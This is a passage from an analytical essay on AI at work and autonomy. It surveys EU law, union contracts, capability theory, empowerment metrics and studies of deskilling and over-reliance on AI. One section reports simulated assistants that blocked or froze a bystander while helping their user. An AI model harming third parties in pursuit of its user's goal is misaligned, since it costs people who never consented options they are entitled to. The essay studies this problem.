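All of this depends on national laws, most of which don't exist yet. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). A directive binds governments, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. New laws might also leave some people worse off. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato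 legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warns that the Czech Republic could use the Directive as a Trojan horse to weaken labour protections in other sectors.

The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to hire, promote or dismiss people, to monitor and evaluate them, or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Developers must design these systems so that humans can oversee them, and employers must tell staff before using one. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

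Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is older and already in force. It restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid it by adding a human who approves whatever the software recommends. Courts have begun to reject this. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers was hardly more than symbolic, and applied Article 22. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it. An insurance reviewer with 12 seconds for each claim might not count as a human decision-maker under these rulings.

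These laws protect the warehouse picker less than the courier. The Directive doesn't cover her because she doesn't work through a platform. If the headset chooses her next shelf only by its location, it probably isn't allocating tasks by her behaviour or traits, so that function may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. An AI system that scores her speed would be high-risk. She could invoke Article 22 if software alone dismissed her, but hardly if it told her to walk faster. European law would therefore give her a better chance of contesting her dismissal than the pace of her work. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) make the general point in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

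The Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act could close part of this gap. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced it in 2025. A second consultation with unions and employers ran until 28 September 2026 and had algorithmic management as one of its five themes, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push*. At the end of November the proposal was still only planned, and Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped to have it adopted in early December. After adoption, Parliament and the member states would have to agree on a text.

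It is also uncertain whether the Act would let people contest anything. When Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* described the Commission's plans, the Commission had not decided whether to include an explicit right to challenge algorithmic decisions. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) explains that unions want humans to keep authority over employment decisions such as dismissal, and want workers involved before an employer introduces a system.

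### Whether a voice changes the result

Formal rights may change nothing at work. The OECD's *AI and work* summarises surveys of manufacturing and finance in seven countries, in which workers tended to have better outcomes where employers consulted them about AI. Consultation may not be the cause, since employers who consult their staff may be better employers in other ways too.

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports on an experiment that avoids some of this difficulty, which the OECD ran in three German manufacturing firms. Workers from the firms took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, and the researchers altered its design in ways meant to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which design to adopt. They agreed on one that, in their judgement, kept the firm's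 productivity gains and improved the job.

The OECD claims only that, "in their judgement", the people involved had agreed on a design that would preserve the productivity gains. Aloisi and De Stefano's article goes further, saying in its summary that consultation did preserve them. Nobody has shown this on a working production line, and Milanez also calls for tests with more participants and in other sectors and countries. The experiment does establish that the two sides' interests were compatible enough for them to find a design both would accept. This is useful to know because companies often defend strict targets by claiming that any concession would reduce output.

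The country may have mattered as well. German workers in any establishment with at least five employees can elect a works council, which has co-decision rights over working hours, monitoring and dismissal procedures, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*. Managers who need the council's agreement to introduce monitoring have a strong reason to compromise, while managers who only have to consult workers might go ahead despite their complaints. AIM-WORK's neutral results for Western Europe fit this explanation, though they don't prove it.

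American unions have to win such powers contract by contract. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, surveyed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. Thirty-eight per cent said that their contract had at least one clause on automated management or monitoring, and 42 per cent didn't know. The most common clause, reported by 23 per cent, requires the employer to notify workers before introducing a new tool. Members who reported a clause also scored about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether they had meaningful input into how their workplace used technology. The difference was three-quarters of a point after adjustment for demographics, sector and union.

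That is a large difference, but the clause may not cause it. Members who go to meetings are more likely to know what is in the contract and to feel that they have a say. Hertel-Fernandez did not check the contracts and says the results are not causal. Unions that prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to have such clauses, as were unions that invited members to bargaining sessions, so the sense of influence may come partly from belonging to an active union.

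Knowing about a system also did not guarantee influence over it. About a quarter of members said they understood how tracking tools affected their job but had no meaningful input into the technology they used. A law that requires only transparency could leave many people in this position.

Members who reported a right to dispute decisions made with tracking data understood the tools better but did not feel they had more influence over technology, which is the most awkward finding for anyone who values contestability. By contrast, advance notice, explanations, and the rights to see and correct data were all associated with a greater sense of influence.

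One possible reason is that a worker disputes a decision after the employer has chosen the tool and set the target, and if she wins, she usually changes the result only for herself. Notice comes while the choice is still open, and a union can use it to bargain for everyone. The survey question also may not have measured the benefit of a right to dispute, since a worker who gets an unjust warning cancelled gains something important but no more say over technology. Hertel-Fernandez did not ask how many people had brought a dispute or how many had won.

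Notice and dispute rights can also work together. The NewsGuild, a union of journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, its president told Axios (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026). At Politico, union members used their contract to force the company into arbitration over AI tools in the newsroom, without any single reporter having to risk her job. In 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract.

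Few American workers could do the same, since nearly 90 per cent have no union representation. Even union contracts do not always cover electronic monitoring where it is common. Retail workers report above-average monitoring, but union members in retail are among the least likely to say that their contract covers it.

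## Range of options: what a person can do or be

The right to leave a job does little for someone who has no better alternative. Two warehouse pickers may have the same headset, contract and appeals panel, but one of them also has savings, a driving licence and an aunt who needs a bookkeeper. Her range of options is wider because the test also counts what she could do outside the warehouse. A deployment can therefore reduce a picker's discretion but widen her range, for instance if the headset cuts down her walking enough that she can take an evening course she was too tired for before.

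### Sen's capability approach

The economist Amartya Sen developed the best-known account of such options, the capability approach, in the 1980s. It has four main concepts:

- Resources are the things a person can use, such as money, a bicycle or a computer program.
- Conversion factors determine what she can get out of a resource. They include her health, her skills, the local roads and the local customs.
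- Functionings are what she does or is, such as being well fed, reading novels or holding a steady job.
- The capability set contains all the combinations of functionings she could choose.

Sen illustrated the difference between functionings and capabilities with two people who eat nothing. One is fasting and could eat, while the other is starving because he can't get food. Similarly, two office workers may both skip lunch, one because she is absorbed in a problem and the other because software logs him as idle if he leaves his desk. An observer who recorded only what they did would miss the difference.

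Conversion factors explain why the same AI tool can help one person and do nothing for another. The voice tool that helped deaf couriers in China would do nothing for a hearing courier, who can already phone the customer. The deaf couriers would also have gained little if customers had hung up on artificial voices.

### A formal account of assistance

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn Sen's approach into a mathematical model of when an AI system assists someone. They write a person's way of living as

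b = f(x; s, c)

where x stands for her resources, c for her own characteristics, s for the conditions of her society and f for the way she uses what she has. Her freedom, Q, is the set of every b she could reach by choosing among the resources and uses open to her. Two parts of Q are especially important. Q* contains the ways of living that keep her above a minimum in basic capabilities such as health, friendship and control over her surroundings. M contains the ways of living that no other available one beats by her own considered values.

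Almost any gadget adds something to Q. A smart speaker lets its owner play music without finding her phone, which London and Heidari count as a weak benefit because for most people it changes nothing important. A meaningful benefit has to improve Q* or M. Their example is an older man with a failing memory who struggles to plan meals and shop for them. A system that helped him could let him keep living independently, and if he loves to cook for friends, it would also preserve part of what he thinks makes his life good.

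The model also sets two limits on what anyone may do to a person through AI. Nobody may empty Q*, and for every life in M, anyone who acts on her through AI must leave her one that is at least as good by her own values. An AI system may therefore remove options that she has no reason to want. But if a daughter installs a monitor in her mother's flat for safety, and the mother cares more about privacy, the daughter has taken away a life her mother preferred. Software that stops a man from sending messages while drunk does not do this to him if he installed it himself when sober.

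London and Heidari regard domination as the opposite of assistance, because the dominating party can get a person to do what it wants regardless of what she values. Their sets of options do not always reveal this power, since the picker with the sensible headset may lose no options until the company uses that power. An investigator therefore has to check contestability separately. The model also describes a person at one moment and treats her characteristics as fixed, so it leaves out any skill she might slowly lose by relying on the system.

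### Capabilities in British workplaces

The Pissarides Review, led by the economist Christopher Pissarides, applied Sen's approach to technology at work in Britain. The Institute for the Future of Work ran the review with Imperial College London and Warwick Business School (*The Final Report of the Pissarides Review*, 2025). The institute's *Worker skills and resilience* explains that the researchers treat offers of retraining, welfare support and social services as resources that people can turn into functionings, Sen's term for what a person does or is. On this view, how a new machine affects a worker depends partly on the support available where she lives.

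For the Review, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of more than 5,000 employees. They used ICECAP-A, a questionnaire about what people can do and be, with questions on stability, attachment, autonomy and achievement. Capabilities differed considerably by age, ethnicity and education. Workers exposed to AI and robotics faced disruption.

The Institute for the Future of Work (2024) reported that, in an earlier study for the Review, quality of life was lower among employees who more often used wearable devices, robotics and AI, and higher among those who felt they had rights at work. Using laptops, smartphones and messaging tools was associated with a better quality of life, according to WORKTECH Academy's *Worker wellbeing impacted by exposure to AI, robotics and wearables*.

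These are correlations, and people with laptops tend to have better jobs in other ways too. The categories also describe devices, not how employers use them. "Wearables" could include both the picker's headset and an alarm a nurse carries for her own protection. The link with rights suggests that the terms of use also matter, but a study would have to compare the same device under different terms to show this.

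### Can options be counted?

It would be convenient to measure a person's range by counting her options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that three plausible assumptions leave no alternative. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, state them roughly as follows:

- No choice: any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom.
- Expansion: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
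- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Suppose Ana can get to work on foot or by bus, and Ben can cycle or take a taxi. By the no-choice axiom, {walk} and {cycle} are equal, so by independence they stay equal when the bus is added to both, giving {walk, bus} and {cycle, bus}. {Bus} and {taxi} are equal for the same reason, and adding cycling to both makes {cycle, bus} equal to {cycle, taxi}. Ana and Ben therefore have equal freedom. Now give Ana the taxi as well. By expansion, {walk, bus} ranks above {walk}. Adding the taxi to both ranks {walk, bus, taxi} above {walk, taxi}, which is equal to every other pair, including Ben's. Repeating these steps for larger sets shows that only the number of options can matter.

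Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this way of counting "naive". Sen rejected the no-choice axiom because he thought it absurd to say that he was equally free whether he was allowed only to walk home from the office normally or only to hop home on one leg. He also argued that permission to hop adds no real freedom if he is already allowed to walk. If worthless options count, a scheduling app that offers a nurse one shift could double her measured freedom by adding a night shift in a town she can't reach.

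One repair is to count only options that some reasonable person in her position might prefer to all the others. The economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed this, but found that it conflicts with the no-choice axiom. If hopping is worthless, adding it to walking changes nothing, so {walk, hop} equals {walk}. By the no-choice axiom, {walk} equals {hop}, so {walk, hop} should also equal {hop}. But adding walking to hopping is a gain, so {walk, hop} must be better than {hop}. If worthwhile options are what matter, the no-choice axiom is the one to give up, since it makes a good single option no better than a bad one.

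Jones and Sugden's standard has a practical advantage over asking only the nurse, because people with few options may learn not to want more. But it requires someone to decide what is reasonable, and an employer might want to make that decision for her.

### The pit and the island

The philosopher Joseph Raz made the case for variety and value with two imaginary people in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A man has fallen into a pit and can't get out. He has enough food and can choose when to eat or whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her day and night, and she must devote every thought to escaping it. Raz thought that neither was autonomous, because the man has only trivial choices and the woman could die from a mistake in any of hers. An adequate range of options was one of his three conditions for autonomy, along with suitable mental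 abilities and independence, as Davradou and Wood (2000) note in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*.

During her shift the picker is a little like the man in the pit, since she decides small things such as how to bend and which hand to use. A courier who is behind with his rent may be closer to the hunted woman, since he makes dozens of decisions on the app each evening, all with the rent in mind. Their situations are far less extreme because both can go home afterwards, and what they can do there matters too.

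Raz suggested that people need options that let them use all the capacities they have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining things and feeling affection. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, objects that an Old Order Amish community might pass this test although it does little to support autonomy. He also thinks that a general list overlooks the options a particular person has built her life around, which he calls vital. If the market ruins a family farmer, a hundred other jobs may not make up for the one he loses. Similarly, a translator who has spent 25 years on Russian poetry could lose a vital option to software even if her total number of options grew, and an investigator who looked only at totals would miss that loss. Others wouldn't necessarily have to keep her in work, because, as Wall grants, that might burden them too much.

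### Empowerment in bits

Researchers in AI and robotics measure something related, which they call empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the greatest influence that an agent's actions could have on later states of the world:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the person's action, S′ is the state of the world some time later, and p(a) is the probability that she takes each action. H measures an observer's uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information, I(A; S′), is how much learning her action reduces the observer's uncertainty about the later state, on average. Empowerment is the highest value of I(A; S′) over all possible choices of p(a).

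Suppose a care home resident has a self-driving wheelchair with four buttons, for the garden, the chapel, the café and the library. If she presses each equally often, an observer guessing where she will go has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Seeing which button she pressed removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits. The home then reprograms the chair so that the garden button takes her to the café and the chapel button takes her to the library. She still has four buttons but can reach only two places, so her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the chair ignored the buttons and chose a destination at random, her empowerment would be zero, even though she would still visit all four places.

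The maximum in the formula matters because people have habits. If she always goes to the garden, the observer learns nothing new from her button, and the mutual information for her actual behaviour is zero. The maximum is still 2 bits, because she could press another button. It therefore counts options she doesn't use, as Sen does for the person who is fasting. Recent work on AI assistants mostly uses "effective empowerment", which drops the maximum and uses the person's actual behaviour, making it easier to compute. But it gives zero both to a resident who always goes to the garden because she loves it and to one whose chair goes nowhere else.

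Empowerment is useful for detecting sham choices. If a firm invites staff to rank their preferred shifts but the software ignores the rankings, ranking them adds zero bits to the staff's empowerment. But where each action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. It then ranks sets the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's rule, so Sen's objection applies to it too. Empowerment also doesn't distinguish threats from offers. A choice between handing over your money and being killed scores 1 bit, the same as a choice between tea and coffee. The picker can always walk to the wrong aisle, and if the company dismissed her for it, the measure would count dismissal as one more outcome she can bring about.

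### Assistants trained to empower

Empowerment appeals to designers because an assistant can try to increase it without knowing what the user wants. Researchers first tried this mainly in simple game-like worlds. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types.

One method of training coding assistants is based on the idea that someone who types predictable text has little influence on how the program turns out. During training, a language model estimated how likely each continuation of a program was, and the assistant learned from the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a set threshold. It thus learned to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. When a second language model played the programmer, its success rate on hard problems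 was on average 192 per cent higher with assistants trained this way than with a conventionally trained baseline.

Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But the trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, while the other made 333, so each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, so people apparently preferred the assistant that did less of their work.

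The study tested only competitive programming problems and did not measure whether anyone ended up with more options. The training method doesn't estimate future options either. It uses predictability as a stand-in, which makes sense for routine code but less so elsewhere. In the woman's message to her brother, the most predictable words may be "I'm sorry", which she has most reason to write herself.

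### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that empowers its user can also take options away from somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in simulated five-by-five grids. A user and a bystander walk towards their own goals, boxes block some of the paths, and an assistant moves boxes to help the user. The bystander counted as disempowered if his effective empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind in two ways.

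| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when it maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. Some blocked him by standing on his goal, and those that could freeze him often did so when he came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as interference, while one maximising the user's empowerment already accounted for them. More powerful assistants did not always do more damage, so their training objective mattered too.

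The percentages depend on comparing the trained assistant with one that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moved the box that held him there. A random assistant would sometimes have freed him, so the trained one counted as disempowering him. But it left him no worse off than an assistant that did nothing would have. Unlike people, the simulated bystanders also couldn't adapt or complain.

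Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers chose to weight both people equally, and they acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

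In their office example of the same problem, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few meeting rooms at the best times. The manager could truthfully tell an investigator that the assistant gives her more options. To find out which options it takes from others, the investigator would have to ask the colleagues who can no longer get a room, even though none of them uses the assistant.

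## Unaided performance: skill and dependence

A medical technician who reads blood oxygen with a device can't do so without it. The test of unaided performance measures how much a person can still do, and judge, without the system. Because people also gain and lose skills for other reasons, an investigator has to test them before and after a period of using the system, and compare their results with those of a group that never used it.

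Suppose a law firm picks ten paralegals at random to read contracts with an AI program for six months, while ten others work without it. At the start, each group works unaided and finds 80 of 100 risky clauses. Six months later, again unaided, the program's users find 70 and the others find 84. The program's effect is (70 − 80) − (84 − 80) = −14 clauses. The users lost 10 clauses they could once find and didn't learn to find the 4 more that they would have without the program. If the firm had tested everyone with the program switched on, it might have seen only a gain.

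The users might also let the program's mistakes through while it is running, even if they would do well without it. To find out, the firm would have to leave the program on and plant errors in its output. There are therefore three losses to look for:

- A skill fades because its owner stops practising it.
- A skill never forms because the system does the work a beginner would have learned from.
- Errors go unnoticed because people stop checking what the system tells them.

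### Skills that fade

Most of the direct evidence on fading comes from colonoscopy. A doctor steers a camera through the bowel looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system, ENDO-AID, in late 2021. The system was then on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before it arrived, 19 endoscopists, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI.

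The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Either the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become so much less watchful that the AI only partly made up for it.

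If the doctors had become less watchful, hospitals may be overestimating what the AI adds. Detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided examinations during the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of these systems may overestimate the benefit in the same way, because the doctors who provide the unaided baseline also use AI on other days.

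Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting decline in unaided polyp detection among doctors in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before, 26.7 per cent with AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards, but once adjusted for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first.

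Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish decline could therefore be a temporary lapse of attention that ends once doctors stop using AI altogether. This is plausible, but the experienced Norwegians got no benefit from AI even while using it, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

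A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. A published letter, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal", although doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the Polish result as an early signal and says it doesn't show that the loss lasts. That seems right, and the Norwegian trial makes a lasting loss look less likely.

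### Skills that never form

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school pupils. They practised maths in four 90-minute sessions at a school in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some used GPT Tutor, which was meant to protect learning, and the rest had no AI. Both tools ran on GPT-4.

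GPT Base raised marks in the practice sessions by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In a later test without AI, the GPT Base pupils scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised without AI. The GPT Tutor pupils did no better than those who had practised without it, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought GPT Tutor had more than doubled what pupils could do. Asking the pupils would not have corrected the mistake, because those who used AI overestimated their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

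Adults learning at work can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. A random half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower, and the gap was largest in debugging, or finding out why code fails. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone.

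The assisted group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last. In the researchers' first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior software developers, suggests that something similar happens outside experiments. Most participants said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because AI had already told them. They still asked about business rules and the design of the whole system.

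Beginners usually learn on easy cases, so a manager may cause this loss through a sensible-sounding policy of giving those cases to AI. A university's chief AI officer, interviewed for Huseynova's *Addressing Deskilling as a Result of Human-AI Augmentation in the Workplace*, advised "Let the AI handle the easy cases" so that staff could save their effort for hard ones. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption mostly record how people use the skills they already have, and contain little evidence of whether newcomers are acquiring any. A firm might therefore notice the loss only when its experienced staff retire. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

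### Which designs go with learning

GPT Tutor gave hints and withheld the answer, so pupils still had to solve the problem. The programmers could choose how to use their assistant, and Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six groups by watching recordings of their screens.

| What they used the assistant for | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
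| A few questions, then all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly finding or checking errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Writing code, then questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The two people in the last row also let the assistant write the code, but they then asked about what it had written, and they did not score low. Asking only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than handing over everything. The groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. Testing whether the approach itself made a difference would require assigning it at random.

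Training with AI can also have good results. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI detection did better in later examinations, though the study covered only six endoscopists. The AI marks a spot on the screen, but the trainee still has to examine it herself.

### Errors that go unnoticed

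People may follow wrong advice even on questions they could have answered themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions determined whether it gave the right answer.

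Compared with working without a chatbot, people's accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Consulting it also made them more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one defined step and keeps control of the reasoning. People who consulted the chatbot accepted its wrong answers 73 per cent of the time, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In a later experiment, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20 to 42 per cent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

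The experiments don't show that anyone lost a skill. On puzzles the chatbot got wrong, people without it did better than people with it, so many of those it misled could probably have solved them alone. Trusting it was also sometimes reasonable. If the chatbot is right with probability p, the first experiment's figures imply an average change in accuracy of 25p − 15(1 − p) points, which is positive whenever p is above 37.5 per cent. Someone who wants to get as many puzzles right as possible should usually accept a good chatbot's answers, but this habit becomes dangerous where a single error could do serious harm.

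Medicine is such a case. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's would be, so the drop would probably affect fewer patients in practice. But the result suggests that skill helps people resist bad advice, though even a lot of it doesn't fully protect them. The problem isn't unique to AI, since physicians in another experiment did about equally badly whether they believed the same wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert.

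### The calculator and the notebook

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still ask what they have to do with freedom. Few people today can do long division as quickly as a bank clerk could in 1930, but relying on a calculator makes nobody less free. A baker who can't work out her prices in her head can still run the bakery as she likes. The worry about losing skills is also at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful.

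The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the sceptic a deeper argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes what he needs to know. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so that it is part of his mind, and that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. If they are right, testing Otto without his notebook would be like testing Inga without some of her memories. An investigator who took away a person's AI system might then impair the abilities she meant to measure.

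But Clark and Chalmers counted a tool as part of the mind only under certain conditions. Otto's notebook is always at hand, he can consult it easily, and he trusts it without hesitation. The information is also there because he accepted it earlier, though they were less sure that this last condition was necessary. A chatbot on a phone can meet the first three conditions but usually fails the last, because it often gives users conclusions they had not already reached. An assistant that only searched its user's own notes would be much closer to Otto's notebook.

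The argument also supports the sceptic less than it seems to, because if a tool can be part of someone's mind, whoever can take it away has great power over that person. Otto owns his notebook, but most people who use a chatbot depend on a company to keep it running.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) answers the calculator objection with three differences between calculators and AI. A calculator takes over one narrow function, while AI can take over judgement. Companies often design AI products to keep people using them. A personalised system also learns more about its users while they practise less. The difference in scope is the most important, because people need judgement to decide when to trust any tool, including the AI. The other two differences explain why dependence might deepen, but not why it would be bad.

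One theory holds that each use of AI transfers a little of the user's autonomy to it without her noticing. Past a certain threshold, she finds it hard to take control back, and eventually she may come to prefer being dependent. The theory is mostly untested, and its definition of lost autonomy is too broad, since a holiday driver who follows her satnav is still going where she wants. But the theory is right that a person needs skill as well as permission to take back control, because switching off the satnav won't help the driver much if she has forgotten how to read a map.

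### When dependence matters

Dependence matters when somebody else can withdraw the tool or raise its price. Suppose a translator earns £3,000 a month with an AI program and could earn £2,400 without it. She would pay up to £600 a month to keep it. After three years she has lost some of her speed and could earn only £1,500 without the program, so she would now pay up to £1,500 for it, even though it has not improved. Competition between suppliers may keep the price low, and nobody could raise it if she owned a copy that ran on her own computer. Calculators are harmless in this respect because they are cheap, many firms make them, and no firm can switch off one it has sold.

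How quickly the translator could recover her skill also matters. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. She might get her speed back in a few months if she had savings to live on, but a doctor whose AI fails in the middle of an examination has no time to practise.

Another reason to worry is that the person may have to judge what the system produces. A calculator is so rarely wrong that its user needs only enough arithmetic to notice a misplaced decimal point. A programmer responsible for AI-written code needs to be able to debug it, and debugging is where the assisted programmers did worst. Huseynova warns that employees whose work AI augments may lose the skills they need to oversee the tool. Employers would then still have someone checking the output, but that person couldn't tell whether it was good.

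In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Patients may be better off with AI even if radiologists become somewhat worse at working alone, so protecting doctors' skills isn't by itself a sufficient reason to keep AI away from them. A hospital that accepts this trade-off should keep testing its radiologists with and without the AI, so that it knows whether they could cope if the AI failed.

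Finally, skill can give people bargaining power, apart from the wage it earns them. The warehouse picker's headset tells her where everything is, so she may never learn the shelves. An investigator could switch the headsets off for a morning, hand out paper lists, and compare her with pickers in a similar warehouse who have always used paper. If she is no faster than a new recruit, while experienced pickers at the other warehouse are twice as fast, the headset has kept her from learning a skill that would have made her hard to replace. If a replacement needed three months to learn the shelves, instead of a few days to get used to the headset, the company would have more reason to listen when she asked for a slower pace.

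## Endorsement: whether a choice is the person's own

Endorsement is whether a person would stand by what they did, and by the way the AI influenced them, once they understood both and had time to think. The woman who asked a chatbot about her brother does well on discretion, contestability, range of options and unaided performance, because she could have closed the window, rung a friend or written a good letter by herself. She might still have sent him a message that she would disown a week later.

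### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what makes a desire someone's own in a 1971 article, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a biscuit. A second-order desire is a desire about a desire, as when a dieter wishes she didn't want the biscuit. If she also wants her wish to lose weight to be the one she acts on, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

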